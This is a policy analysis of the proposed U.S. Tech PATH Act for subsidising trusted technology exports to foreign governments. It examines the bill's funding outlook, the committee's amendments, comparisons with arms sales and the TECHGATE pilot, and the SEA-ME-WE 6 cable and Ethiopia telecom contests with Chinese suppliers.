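The House passed its bill, H.R. 8595, on July 15 by 217 votes to 209, according to the legislative news site Legis1. The Program's money would most naturally come from the bill's main economic aid account, National Security Investment Programs. The report accompanying the bill sets aside $750 million of that account for the administration's America First Opportunity Fund, far more than the account's $123 million increase. The Program would therefore compete for what is left with work on agriculture, education, energy and democratic government. It would need $100 million, about 1.5 percent of the account, but each of those other programs has defenders in Congress and the Program does not yet exist.

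The president's request would eliminate the economic aid account and provide $5 billion for the America First Opportunity Fund. The White House's *Department of State and Other International Programs* lists the fund's purposes as ending mass illegal immigration, securing critical minerals, "countering adversarial expansion" and supporting partners such as Jordan and the Philippines. Helping a government turn down a Chinese network would fit the third purpose fairly well, and the administration could probably pay for such help from this fund whether or not S. 4570 passed. But the budget chapter doesn't mention the CDT Fund, and it proposes cutting the State Department by 29 percent, so new programs would face stiff competition for money.

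If neither chamber provided new money and the State Department used what the CDT Fund already has, subsidizing a ministry's cloud contract would leave less for the fund's original work, such as cybersecurity training or help for a government whose systems hackers had shut down. The Foreign Relations Committee's members might accept that trade-off, but the bill doesn't require them to make it openly.

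Staff are also scarce. The bill calls for full-time technology experts at embassies but provides no separate money for them. The department's 2025 reorganization cut 1,680 positions paid from its main operating account, according to the Congressional Research Service, while the department hired about 400 people to take over work from the U.S. Agency for International Development. The president's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the department's total employment by fewer than 200.

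Even an immediate appropriation looks unlikely. Until December 11, 2026, the government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies at roughly the previous year's funding. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap is the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, expected one lasting until February or March and had heard nobody talk about finishing the regular spending bills.

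Stopgap laws usually bar agencies from starting new programs unless Congress makes an exception. The White House has asked for exceptions and additions for defense, the Golden Dome missile defense project, wildfires and other priorities. So even if S. 4570 became law in December, the Program would probably have to wait for a full-year spending law in 2027.

### What the committee changed

Senator Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, and Shaheen is its senior Democrat. The committee approved the bill in a batch on June 17, four weeks after its introduction. Risch opened the meeting by predicting that the committee could get through its agenda "relatively quickly" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee transcript, 2026). Approval in a batch suggests that no committee member wanted to contest the bill, but it is weak evidence of what any one senator thinks of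 it.

The text that the committee reported on July 27 closely follows the draft Shaheen and Ricketts had offered. The amounts of money, the eight-year limit and the human rights rules stayed as they were in the introduced bill. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Introduced bill | Committee's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Priority list | Named products, without requiring that they be trusted | Trusted technology only |
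| Products added | None | Broadband equipment; cybersecurity training and consulting |
| Industry experts | No role | Advise buyers and help set priorities, as appropriate |
| Risk assessment | Before approval, with no duty to send it to Congress | Goes to Congress before approval, with yearly updates |
| Committees receiving reports | Senate Foreign Relations; House Foreign Affairs | Adds Senate Commerce; House Energy and Commerce |
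| Agencies named for coordination | Included Homeland Security and the Export-Import Bank | Drops both |
| Office staff | Experience in grants and evaluation | Adds experience in selling, deploying or buying technology |
| Special hiring powers | Up to ten people outside the normal hiring and pay rules, for two years | Removed |
| Technology careers for diplomats | No provision | Study of a dedicated career track |
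| Source of funds | No provision | Section 11 |

The first change fixed what was probably an oversight. The introduced bill defined trusted technology and listed it among the Program's purposes, but its priority list covered processors, routers and AI models in general. Read literally, the list could have included a Huawei router.

Yearly risk assessments are probably the most useful addition for Congress. Under the introduced bill, the State Department could have judged a country's record on diverting technology once, before approving the partnership, and kept the result to itself. If the bill becomes law in this form, the committees will be able to see whether a partner's record gets worse after it has received American technology.

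The office now needs people who know the technology business, but the committee removed the department's power to hire them quickly and pay them more. The introduced bill would have let the department pay each of the ten special hires up to just under $200,000 a year, the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior officials. Ten people at that rate would have used nearly the whole $2 million budget in one year, and the committee did not raise the budget.

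The two dropped agencies could still take part, since the department may coordinate with any relevant agency. But leaving out the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, is odd because the president's budget request would more than double the bank's operating budget. The request would also cut the operating budgets of the two finance and development agencies still on the list, the Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency.

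Committee politics may explain some of this. In the Senate, the Banking Committee oversees the Export-Import Bank, and the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security and federal hiring rules. The sponsors gave the leaders of those committees less reason to object on the floor by dropping all three subjects. This is a guess, but it fits the addition of the Commerce Committee to the list of committees that receive reports.

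### Support and opposition

After the vote, Risch and Shaheen jointly credited the bill with boosting "American technological competitiveness" in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Read Out* (2026). They named it alongside bills on Sudan and on the AUKUS defense partnership with Australia and Britain. Risch's support as chairman matters more than the number of cosponsors because he would have a large say over which of the committee's bills go into any larger package. In the committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen Secures Key Foreign Policy Wins in Committee Business Meeting*, Shaheen promised to work to advance the bill but gave no timetable.

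According to MeriTalk's *Sens. Shaheen, Ricketts Push Tech Export Bill for Allies*, Ricketts said the bill would support the president's program for exporting complete packages of American AI. The bill also allows the Program to support Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative on AI and chip supply chains. Neither the sponsors' release nor the committee's later statements cite a White House endorsement.

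The sponsors' release also lists no endorsements from companies, trade associations or outside experts. Sponsors often collect endorsements before introducing a bill, and American cloud companies, chip designers and AI developers would have an interest in this one. The new role for industry experts suggests that someone in industry may have commented on the draft, though the committee has not named anyone.

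Open opposition is just as hard to find. The Chinese Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when Alper asked for comment in May, and no member of Congress appears to have campaigned against the bill. This may reflect agreement, or it may mean that few people have had to take a position. A senator who dislikes foreign aid can ignore an authorization on the calendar, but would have more reason to object if Senate leaders tried to pass it or appropriators proposed $100 million for it.

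### The position in December 2026

The committee's report of July 27 is the latest action in the Senate's record of the bill, and there is no sign of a floor vote since then. The bill does not appear to have a companion in the House. The House could take up the Senate's bill without one, but a companion would give the measure a sponsor there and let a House committee start work early.

Neither the printed bill nor the committee's statements include a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of most bills committees approve. An estimate would probably treat the $502 million as spending that depends on later appropriations, unless the agency's analysts read section 11 as ruling out new money. The estimate would be useful mainly for showing how quickly the analysts expected the State Department to spend the money.

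The Senate could still pass the bill by unanimous consent, which takes minutes but fails if a single senator objects. There seems to be too little time for a full debate. According to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), which quotes Politico, Congress returned on November 30 with less than three weeks scheduled before the end of its term. It still had to handle government funding, the annual defense policy bill, the farm bill, nominations and other bills that Republican leaders wanted. If the Senate did pass the bill, the House would have only a few days to act.

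The defense policy bill, formally the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), offers a better route. Because Congress passes one every year, members try to attach measures that would never get floor time alone. The CDT Fund became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2024. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 included the Senate's State Department authorization bill. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch on Priorities Included in FY2026 NDAA*, Risch noted that the committee had passed such bills for many years.

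Last year's negotiations also suggest that bipartisan additions are the ones that survive. The House Foreign Affairs Committee split its own State Department authorization into several bills, according to the American Foreign Service Association, which represents U.S. diplomats (AFSA, 2026). Most became partisan and could not pass, and only the three bipartisan ones got into the NDAA. S. 4570 has sponsors from both parties and the support of the committee's chairman, so it appears to fit that pattern. Its weakness is that it appears to have no House sponsor, so House negotiators would have to accept a $500 million authorization that no House member had proposed. There is no public sign that either the defense bill or a State Department authorization for fiscal 2027 includes it.

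The bill will die when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes before then, either alone or as part of another measure. To revive it, a senator would have to reintroduce the text under a new number in the next Congress, and the Foreign Relations Committee would have to approve it again. The committee could move faster the second time, since its staff have already negotiated the wording.

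Shaheen probably would not be there to do it. She announced in March 2025 that she would not run for reelection in 2026, so her term ends with this Congress and the committee will need a new senior Democrat. Whoever takes up the bill would also have to decide whether to keep 2031 as its final year. Keeping it would leave less time to use the same $500 million, while a later date would make it easier to argue for a slower start.

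## Two models for the Program: arms sales and a 2025 pilot

Shaheen and Ricketts argue that technology buyers need what arms buyers already have. They are referring to Foreign Military Sales, the program through which foreign governments buy American weapons from the U.S. government. That program has decades of results, but weapons are very different from software. A closer model is the Technology Gateway Program (TECHGATE), a pilot worth up to $25 million that would help foreign governments buy trusted technology. The State Department advertised it in July 2025, ten months before the senators introduced their bill, and it has almost no public results so far.

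### How a government buys American arms

A purchase begins with a letter of request, in which a foreign defense ministry describes what it wants, often after talking to the officers who handle arms sales at the American embassy. The State Department decides whether to allow the sale. The administration must also notify Congress of large sales, and Congress then has 30 days to object, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies. Congress can stop a sale by joint resolution but has never managed to.

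The Pentagon then sends the buyer a letter of offer and acceptance, which sets out the equipment, the estimated price, the delivery schedule and the terms. The letter becomes an agreement between the two governments when the buyer signs it and pays a deposit. One of the U.S. armed services buys the equipment from the manufacturer under the rules it follows for its own purchases, often by adding the foreign order to an American one. The buyer pays the equipment's final cost, plus an administrative fee that funds the government staff who run the sales. The fee has been 3.2 percent for most sales since 2018.

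The Pentagon calls its standard offer the "total package approach". A country that buys fighter jets can also buy training for its pilots and mechanics, spare parts, manuals, test equipment and years of technical support, so that it can fly the aircraft.

Most buyers use their own money. Arms sales through the program reached $117.9 billion in fiscal 2024, a record at the time, and foreign governments paid $96.9 billion of that themselves. Governments that cannot pay may receive Foreign Military Financing, mostly State Department grants for buying American arms. Congress provides about $6 billion a year for it in the regular budget, and roughly three quarters goes to Israel and Egypt. The Tech PATH Act would combine help with buying and money to buy with, but the Program's $100 million a year would be about a sixtieth of Foreign Military Financing's budget.

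After delivery, the Pentagon carries out end-use monitoring. American officers monitor most items during their ordinary visits, but they count sensitive items, such as shoulder-fired missiles, by serial number on a fixed schedule.

### Delays and gaps in monitoring

Taiwan agreed to buy 66 new F-16 fighters in 2019, and Lockheed Martin delivered the first in March 2025. Crowded factories cause much of this kind of delay, but the sales process adds to it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2017 that better-defined requests could speed up purchases. A Pentagon team reported in 2023 that poorly defined requests were still a problem, along with slow reviews of whether the United States could release sensitive technology, slow contracting and limited factory capacity. President Trump ordered further reforms in April 2025.

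The sponsors want to streamline technology purchases, but the arms sales program they cite as a model is one that both the Biden and Trump administrations have tried to speed up. Unlike weapons, a cloud account doesn't have to be built in a factory. A health ministry that wants one could still have to wait for reviews, though, because the bill requires several before any money is spent.

Monitoring has been uneven too. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion worth of sensitive American weapons in Ukraine, or 59 percent of the total. Most of those weapons were aid, and the inspectors were working in a war, but the same monitoring rules apply to sales. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's checks in Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador concentrated on whether equipment was secure and accounted for, and did little to establish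 how its owners used it. In 2018 Guatemalan authorities had sent American-supplied jeeps to the offices of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, apparently to intimidate it.

The bill relies on end-use monitoring to prevent abuse as well as diversion. But it is harder to check how buyers use a product than whether they still have it, even for physical goods such as jeeps.

### How far the comparison holds for software

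Arms buyers put up with the process partly because they have few alternatives. American manufacturers need government permission to export fighters, and few other countries make comparable ones. Some buyers bypass Foreign Military Sales and buy directly from the manufacturer under a State Department license. The department authorized $200.8 billion of these direct commercial sales in fiscal 2024, although many authorizations never lead to a delivery. With that option available, even arms buyers often choose to go through the U.S. government because they want its help.

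A foreign government that needs an AI model usually doesn't need Washington's permission. It can open an account with an American developer or download a Chinese model in an afternoon. Large orders of advanced AI chips are an exception, because many countries need an American export license for them. For most other products, the Program would have to be useful enough to attract buyers who could easily buy without it, and it would lose more customers to long waits than the Pentagon does in arms sales.

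Foreign Military Sales also lets buyers benefit from the Pentagon's size. A small air force that needs a dozen missiles can join an American order for thousands. The bill has no equivalent. It doesn't make the State Department the buyer, and it bars the department from demanding terms that American companies wouldn't accept voluntarily. Yet the federal government has bargaining power in this market. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their AI services for $1. The bill wouldn't extend such prices to foreign ministries, though the department could ask the companies to consider offering them.

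Lock-in also differs between arms and AI. The Netherlands flew F-16s from 1979 to 2024 and needed American parts and upgrades throughout. If a ministry's software sends requests to an AI model over the internet, its engineers can often switch to a rival's model by changing a few settings and repeating their tests. A subsidy that wins the first contract for a model may therefore secure only a year or two of business. Cloud providers are harder to leave, because moving years of records is expensive and staff learn one company's tools. Mobile networks and undersea cables are most like arms, because they have few suppliers and the equipment lasts for many years.

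The long planning cycle of arms sales would suit AI badly. A missile specified in a letter of offer can still be in production when the order comes up, but an AI model named in an agreement might be out of date before the ministry's staff finished their training. The department could instead agree on a budget and a performance standard and let the ministry choose the model later. It would then have to approve the money before completing a detailed review of the product.

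Training, maintenance, grants and help with writing a good request all carry over well from arms sales to technology exports. They would be worth having even if the U.S. government never bought anything on a ministry's behalf. The parts of the arms program that give Washington control over the buyer (export permission, decades of spare parts, inspections by serial number) carry over partly to networks and data centers, but hardly at all to AI models. So the sponsors' comparison is a better argument for the telecom and data center parts of their bill than for the AI models, which have drawn the most attention.

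### TECHGATE's terms

In July 2025 the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which would also run the Program, invited organizations to apply for a single award of up to $25 million over 36 months. The bureau could extend the award to up to four and a half years in total without a new competition. The State Department's *Notice of Funding Opportunity (NOFO): Technology Gateway Program (TECHGATE)* (2025) offers foreign governments a "total package approach", a phrase the Pentagon uses.

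The notice lists $13 million from a general economic aid account and $12 million from an account for Europe, Eurasia and Central Asia. TECHGATE is nominally open to the whole world, but presumably only the $13 million could pay for work in Africa, Latin America or most of Asia. The State Department's *Technology Gateway (TECHGATE) Program Preliminary Scope of Work*, an attachment with nearly the same text as the notice, gives the maximum as $13 million. The bureau may have added the regional money later without updating the attachment. Its listing *TECHGATE* (2025) on the federal grants site confirms the $25 million ceiling.

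The winner would act as an "implementer", a contractor that does the buying and installation for the foreign government. A request would go through these steps:

1. The bureau or a U.S. embassy passes a foreign government's request to the implementer, which does not look for countries itself.
2. The implementer checks whether the request suits its purpose, whether the equipment would work there, and whether the government could afford to keep it.
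3. It estimates the cost, collects and judges bids where appropriate, and sends the bureau a proposal.
4. If the bureau approves, the implementer buys, ships and installs the products and trains the staff.
5. It leaves the government with a plan for paying the bills after the aid ends.

The implementer could not sell its own products through TECHGATE unless a grants officer gave written permission "in unique circumstances". A for-profit company would also need explicit authorization to keep a profit from the award. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the implementer could still favor suppliers it knows well, since the notice calls for one with "existing relationships and distribution rights with suppliers". The notice also encourages consortiums but does not make clear whether the sales ban covers every member.

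TECHGATE has five categories of assistance: basic hardware, software, cybersecurity, telecommunications components and AI. The AI category covers computing hardware, data pipelines and labeling systems, models, and applications for specific uses. Including data labeling makes sense, because a ministry that wants a model to work in a local language may need people to prepare examples. Because telecommunications is expensive, the pilot would fund only small purchases in that category, so it can do little in the market where the comparison with arms sales fits best.

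The bureau reserved the right to require that products meet American government security standards, and to order outside audits or tests before a purchase. That is more specific than anything in the bill, but the bureau left the method of checking security to work out with the implementer after the award. In the notice, the bureau also asked for products with at least five years of vendor support wherever possible. Router manufacturers can often promise that, but AI developers commonly retire a model from their paid services within a year or two. A strict reading would push the implementer toward hardware over AI models, unless the bureau accepted support for a developer's service as a whole.

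### How much of the bill comes from TECHGATE

Section 4(b)(4) of the bill describes the help the Program would offer, and much of it closely follows the TECHGATE notice. The table compares the notice with the committee's replacement text in the U.S. Senate's *U.S. Tech PATH Act* (2026).

| Subject | TECHGATE notice | Section 4(b)(4) |
|---|---|---|
| The offer | "total package approach" | "comprehensive package" |
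| Aim of sharing knowledge | Buyers can "independently modernize and secure systems" | Buyers can "modernize and secure systems" |
| Rules for sellers | "clear parameters" for "supplier entry and eligibility" | "clear guidelines" for "supplier entry and eligibility" |
| Studies before purchase | Feasibility and sustainability assessments | Feasibility studies and sustainability assessments |
| Skills for the buyer | "research and procurement, logistics, deployment, and configuration" | The same words, then "to ensure a long-term arrangement with United States suppliers" |
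| After the aid ends | "long-term strategy" to "procure and budget for" products | The same two phrases |

The bill as introduced was even closer to the notice, listing "technical and system complexity" and "absorptive capacity" in the same order. The committee's replacement breaks up that list with new verbs. The bill's annual report to Congress would have to cover progress and results, next steps and challenges, much like TECHGATE's quarterly reports. Either the drafters worked from the notice or somebody at the State Department helped them. In effect, the bill would put a department pilot into law and make it much larger.

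Two of the bill's wording changes put more emphasis on continued business with American suppliers. The bill drops "independently" from the aim of the training and adds the long-term arrangement with those suppliers. TECHGATE was also meant to encourage lasting business with trusted suppliers, but it aimed to make buyers able to manage alone and allowed the implementer to suggest open-source software in place of commercial products. A ministry that learned to run open-source software well would be a success for TECHGATE, but less clearly a success under the bill's wording.

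The bill leaves out the ban on contractors selling their own products and the notice's "best value" requirement. The department could write both into its contracts, and probably would if it used TECHGATE as a template. The bill also leaves open who chooses a ministry's cloud company. Under the TECHGATE template, the contractor would recommend a supplier and the bureau would approve the choice.

Private companies would lose some access to assistance under the bill. TECHGATE can help civilian operators of critical infrastructure and, case by case, other private firms, while the bill directs assistance to government agencies. So a private mobile operator, often the company that decides whether to buy from Huawei, might get help only through the bill's provisions for mixing public and private finance.

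The bill is broader than the TECHGATE pilot in its choice of countries. TECHGATE is for governments chosen "in accordance with their alignment" with American foreign policy and security interests, while the bill would have the department consider the risk of Chinese adoption when deciding which governments to approach. The bill also adds human rights vetting, risk assessments for Congress and GAO audits, which take more staff time than anything the pilot requires.

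### The award to Cadmus

The department expected to choose an implementer in September 2025. On February 26, 2026, Cadmus (2026), a consulting firm in Arlington, Virginia, announced that it had won the three-year award. The release doesn't include the amount or the date the department signed. Cadmus described TECHGATE as a "platform for commercial diplomacy" and promised to showcase American technology and help American firms enter foreign markets. The release emphasizes selling more than the notice, which described the implementer as "supplier-agnostic", but a press release is weak evidence of how a contractor will judge bids.

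GovCon Wire's *Cadmus Books $200M USAID Contract for Enhanced Digital Programs* describes an earlier five-year contract for Cadmus to help the U.S. Agency for International Development bring digital technology into its aid programs. The contract's value was eight times TECHGATE's maximum. Cadmus may have received far less than the full sum, because foreign aid work moved to the State Department in July 2025, but the contract suggests that the firm could manage a larger program.

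There is no public record of TECHGATE delivering anything. As of early December 2026, neither the department nor Cadmus appears to have named a country that has received equipment, a product or a completed training course. In a seemingly similar project, the bureau is helping Tonga move important government data to a trusted cloud, according to the U.S. Trade and Development Agency (USTDA). Nothing public connects that work to TECHGATE, and another of the bureau's aid programs could be paying for it.

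The lack of public news about the pilot is weak evidence of failure. The notice gave the implementer six months to set up its systems for buying and for judging requests, a period that ends in about August 2026 if it began with the announcement. First deliveries could easily come later. The quarterly reports go to the bureau, which doesn't have to publish them. But Congress may have to decide on a $500 million program before learning whether the $25 million one works.

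Even complete reports might not answer that question. TECHGATE's standard indicators count the studies, the organizations reached, the deals, the deals involving an American company, and the private investment that follows. They do not record whether the buyer had a Chinese offer, whether it would have bought American technology anyway, or whether it still uses the product a year later. The total could include a large deal with a government that had already chosen an American cloud company. The bureau can add indicators for individual projects, and a record of competing offers would be the most useful one. Applicants also had little reason to focus on lasting results, because the notice gives sustainability 5 points out of 100 despite calling it "a key priority."

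### Whether the bureau could run something much larger

The department first posted TECHGATE on July 11, 2025, according to HigherGov (2025), a site that tracks federal grants. The same day, it fired nine to eleven people from the bureau in charge of the pilot, Cybersecurity Dive reported that month. Five of them were on the eight-person team for relations with individual countries and regions. Two more came from the office that manages the bureau's foreign aid, including its deputy director, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025).

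The department also broke up the bureau, moving its cybersecurity division to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats and its communications and strategy staff to an under secretary's office. The digital freedom office, which promoted human rights online, effectively closed. The bureau kept its foreign aid team and its division for internet governance, technical standards and the digital economy. A plan to bring in AI specialists and quantum scientists from other offices failed when the department largely eliminated those offices.

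Some of these losses matter little for a procurement program, and the aid team, which the Program needs most, survived. The bureau used to report to the deputy secretary and now reports to the under secretary for economic growth. This change may suit the promotion of American exports, but GAO warned Congress in April 2025 that the reorganization could end the bureau's direct access to the department's leadership, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Watchdog cites potential improvements for State’s cyber diplomacy office amid agency reorg* (2025). The Program would depend on cooperation from the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and a lower-ranking bureau may find it harder to get quick answers from them.

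Losing the cybersecurity division is probably more serious. Somebody has to judge whether a product is trusted and whether a partner might let Chinese users into its computers, and the department's best-qualified people for this now work in another bureau with different priorities. Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told Cybersecurity Dive that separate reporting chains were "a recipe for turf wars". In March 2026, Inside Cybersecurity's *Ex-cyber diplomat* carried a similar warning that the new bureau might conflict with the existing structure. The department said in 2025 that many of the offices it was closing were outdated or duplicated other work.

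Much of what is known about the cuts comes from unnamed officials who spoke in the days after the firings. One of them told Cybersecurity Dive that the bureau's work had "ground to a halt", but TECHGATE's work stopped only briefly, if at all. In August the bureau was answering applicants' questions, and by February it had a contractor. It may have hired since, but no headcount for 2026 appears to be public.

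The bill's $500 million is twenty times TECHGATE's maximum. Since the pilot's money covers three years, yearly spending would rise less, to about ten to twelve times the pilot's. Contractors could handle most of the extra buying, shipping and training, as Cadmus does for the pilot, but not the decisions that the bill assigns to the Secretary of State. With twenty partner governments, the department would have to send Congress twenty updated risk assessments every year, in addition to handling the human rights vetting, the monitoring and the findings on which products to trust.

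The arms program pays for such work through its fees. A 3.2 percent fee on $500 million of purchases would raise $16 million, eight times the $2 million the bill authorizes for the Program's office. The bill has no fee, and adding one would make the American offer slightly more expensive. Without more staff, the bureau could probably still spend $100 million a year, but it would have to either make ministries wait for its reviews or do the reviews quickly and badly.

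## Two earlier contests with Chinese suppliers: a submarine cable and Ethiopia's mobile network

Neither Foreign Military Sales nor TECHGATE offers much evidence on whether American help can win a sale that a Chinese company would otherwise have made. The U.S. government tried to win such sales twice in 2020 and 2021, both times in telecommunications, one of the bill's five categories. It offered $3.8 million in training grants to telecom companies along the route of a submarine cable from Singapore to France, and the American supplier won the contract. In Ethiopia, it offered a loan of up to $500 million to a group that wanted to run a mobile network, but the group chose Huawei for everywhere outside the capital. The cable effort succeeded with less money mainly because diplomats also threatened sanctions.

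### How SubCom won the cable

SEA-ME-WE 6 is a fiber-optic cable that runs about 21,700 kilometers between Singapore and Marseille, with landings in South Asia, the Middle East and Egypt. More than a dozen companies agreed to share the cost, including three Chinese state-owned carriers, Microsoft, France's Orange, and national operators such as Telecom Egypt and Sri Lanka Telecom. They all had to agree on who would make and lay the cable.

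Most of the public account of that choice comes from a March 2023 Reuters investigation, which the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reprinted. Reuters relied on six anonymous people who were directly involved, and no public document confirms the bids. The evidence for Washington's role is firmer, because the U.S. Trade and Development Agency confirmed the grants and a State Department official confirmed the lobbying.

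HMN Tech, formerly Huawei's submarine cable business, bid about $500 million. Huawei says it sold the last of its stake in 2020. SubCom, from New Jersey, bid close to $750 million. The opening of the same investigation, in IEEE ComSoc's *Geopolitical tensions arise in Asia over subsea fiber optic cable projects*, attributes part of the difference to large subsidies from Beijing. In mid-2020 the members verbally agreed to choose HMN Tech, with SubCom as the backup.

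The U.S. government was already backing SubCom, which had successfully applied for loans from the Export-Import Bank. The Commerce Department had also enlisted American embassies to help. Ambassadors in at least six countries wrote to local carriers about the benefits of closer cooperation with the United States. Diplomats also met executives in at least five countries and warned them that the United States might soon sanction HMN Tech. They said sanctions would prevent American technology companies, the likeliest big customers for the cable's capacity, from using it. One Asian executive left with a printed spreadsheet showing how sanctions would make the cable almost worthless. "They said we'd go bankrupt," the executive told Reuters, calling it "a persuasive argument."

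By the end of 2020, Orange, Bharti Airtel of India, Telecom Egypt, Sri Lanka Telecom and Bangladesh's state cable company had told their partners they were having second thoughts. The group asked both suppliers for a final offer in February 2021. SubCom lowered its bid to nearly $600 million and HMN Tech lowered its bid to $475 million. Microsoft, Orange and Singtel of Singapore argued that SubCom's offer was better, given the risk of sanctions. The Chinese carriers strongly disagreed.

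A majority voted for SubCom in late 2021. China Telecom and China Mobile, which were to own 20 percent of the cable between them, left because Beijing would not approve their involvement with SubCom as the contractor. China Unicom stayed. Two new investors from Malaysia and Indonesia joined, and some remaining members raised their stakes to cover the shortfall. SubCom announced the contract in February 2022, and that June a White House fact sheet said the government had "collectively helped secure" it.

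The training grants went to five companies on the route. Telecom Egypt and a Bharti Airtel subsidiary got $1 million each, while Djibouti Telecom, Sri Lanka Telecom and Dhiraagu of the Maldives got $600,000 each. The Trade and Development Agency told Reuters that it had offered the companies the money in return for choosing SubCom.

### Grants, price and the threat of sanctions

Even after its price cut, SubCom cost $125 million more than HMN Tech, about 33 times the value of the grants. The members could still have found SubCom the better buy if they feared sanctions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a working cable was worth $1 billion to them and a sanctioned one was worth nothing. At the first bids, which were $250 million apart, SubCom made sense only if they put the chance of sanctions above 25 percent. The final offers lowered that threshold to 12.5 percent, and the grants lowered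 it to about 12.1 percent. Without any fear of sanctions, HMN Tech would have been the better buy at all of these prices. Assuming a different value for the cable would change the percentages, but the grants would be just as small beside the price cut.

SubCom's price cut therefore mattered a good deal, because it halved the risk that the members had to believe in to choose SubCom. It is unclear how much of the cut Washington paid for. The Export-Import Bank loans may have helped, but SubCom was about to lose its largest customer of the year and could also have found savings on its own.

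The members' behavior also suggests that the grants were secondary. Orange and the Bangladeshi company turned against HMN Tech though neither was on the agency's list of grant recipients, and all five members that wavered reportedly turned against it mostly because they feared sanctions. The grants may have mattered more to the smallest members. If Djibouti Telecom held 2 percent of the cable, its share of the price gap was $2.5 million, and a $600,000 grant would have offset about a quarter of that, though in training rather than cash.

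Concern about espionage seems to have persuaded fewer of the owners. The State Department official told Reuters that HMN Tech could hide surveillance equipment in the cable, but offered no evidence. Executives remembered the argument about customers, which they could accept without believing the claims about Chinese spying, as long as they thought Washington might act on its suspicions.

Washington acted, but more narrowly than the diplomats had suggested. Light Reading's *US hardball drove Chinese vendor from huge cable project* describes the warning as a threat to ban American companies from buying capacity on the cable. In December 2021 the Commerce Department put HMN Tech on the Entity List, citing its plans to acquire American technology for China's military. The listing restricts sales to HMN Tech but does not by itself stop an American company from renting capacity on a cable it has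 built. The owners had spent most of 2020 and 2021 weighing the threat without knowing what form it would take.

### The cable in 2026

SEA-ME-WE 6 is still unfinished. TeleGeography's *SeaMeWe-6*, an entry in the research firm's cable database, lists 2027 as the year the cable is expected to enter service, SubCom as the supplier, and China Unicom as one of the 16 owners. Converge Digest reported that SubCom and Telecom Egypt completed the cable's two Egyptian landings in July 2025.

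War is the main obstacle to completing SEA-ME-WE 6. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that trouble in the Red Sea, including Houthi attacks, has put several unfinished cables on hold, this one among them. The owners had hoped to bypass the Red Sea with a branch through the Persian Gulf to Bahrain and then overland across Saudi Arabia, but fighting in the Gulf appears to have delayed that too. In June, The Circuit's *Middle East cable delays threaten region's digital hub ambitions* (2026) reported that such delays would probably continue despite the ceasefire between the United States and Iran.

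None of this is SubCom's fault, and the same problems have delayed other builders' cables. Still, more than a year and a half passed between the verbal agreement with HMN Tech and the contract with SubCom. Nobody can know whether a cable ordered in 2020 would have been through the Red Sea before the Houthi attacks on shipping began in late 2023, but the contest left less time to build it before then.

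In 2023 Chinese state carriers were planning a $500 million cable to rival SEA-ME-WE 6. HMN Tech was to build it with Chinese state subsidies, according to the Reuters reporting in IEEE ComSoc's *China plans $500 million subsea internet cable to rival US-backed project*. If the carriers complete it, Washington's success in keeping HMN Tech out of SEA-ME-WE 6 will have indirectly helped the company get another cable project.

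HMN Tech's overall market share did fall. Measured by length, it supplied 18 percent of the cables that entered service in the four years to 2023, but it was due to build only 7 percent of those then under development, according to TeleGeography figures published in Prothom Alo. Reuters took this as a sign that the American campaign was working. But the campaign consisted largely of diplomatic pressure and restrictions, so the decline is weak evidence about the effect of grants or loans.

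### Ethiopia's license and the $500 million offer

Until 2021 Ethiopia had one phone company, the state-owned Ethio Telecom, and Huawei was among its main suppliers. In May 2021 the government awarded a license for a private competitor to the Global Partnership for Ethiopia, which had bid $850 million. The group brought together Kenya's Safaricom, its affiliates Vodafone and Vodacom, Japan's Sumitomo, and CDC Group, a development investor owned by the British government. MTN of South Africa bid $600 million with backing from China's state-owned Silk Road Fund, the South China Morning Post reported.

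Ethiopia was offering more than one license. It rejected MTN's bid because it was too low, according to TeleGeography's *All Change in Ethiopia*. MTN could presumably have entered the market alongside Safaricom by paying more, though many observers saw the contest as a duel between American and Chinese money.

The U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) offered the group a loan of up to $500 million toward the license and the design, construction and operation of the network. The official description, quoted in Capacity's *US backs Vodafone-led bid for Ethiopia licence with $500m*, says the project would improve connectivity "while utilising trusted technology". The Tech PATH Act would later give that phrase a legal definition. In Ethiopia, its meaning depended on the terms of the loan, and press accounts of those terms differ.

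*US wields a new weapon against Huawei* (2021) reported that the group could not deploy any Chinese network equipment. Other reports described a narrower condition, under which the group could not spend the loan on equipment from Huawei or ZTE. Under that condition, Safaricom could have spent the American loan on the license and Nokia equipment and bought from Huawei with its own money, so the loan would not necessarily have reduced Huawei's sales.

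### A loan delayed by war

The DFC paused its investments in Ethiopia within days of the award, according to TechCentral's *US sanctions complicate Vodafone consortium's Ethiopia entry* (2021). Washington had imposed economic sanctions in response to the war the Ethiopian government was fighting in the northern region of Tigray. Safaricom later disclosed that the DFC had special approval for selected investments in the country, including this one, Money in Africa reported. But in October 2021 the DFC was still withholding the money while it weighed the escalation of the conflict, according to Mwanaspoti's *US delays Sh54bn loan for Safaricom Ethiopia entry*.

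In a statement that Money in Africa quoted, the agency explained that the secretary of state had legally determined that Ethiopia's government had engaged in "a pattern of gross violations of human rights". The Tech PATH Act's vetting might produce similar findings. Withholding the loan may have been justified, but it meant Washington could not use the loan to compete with Huawei in the meantime.

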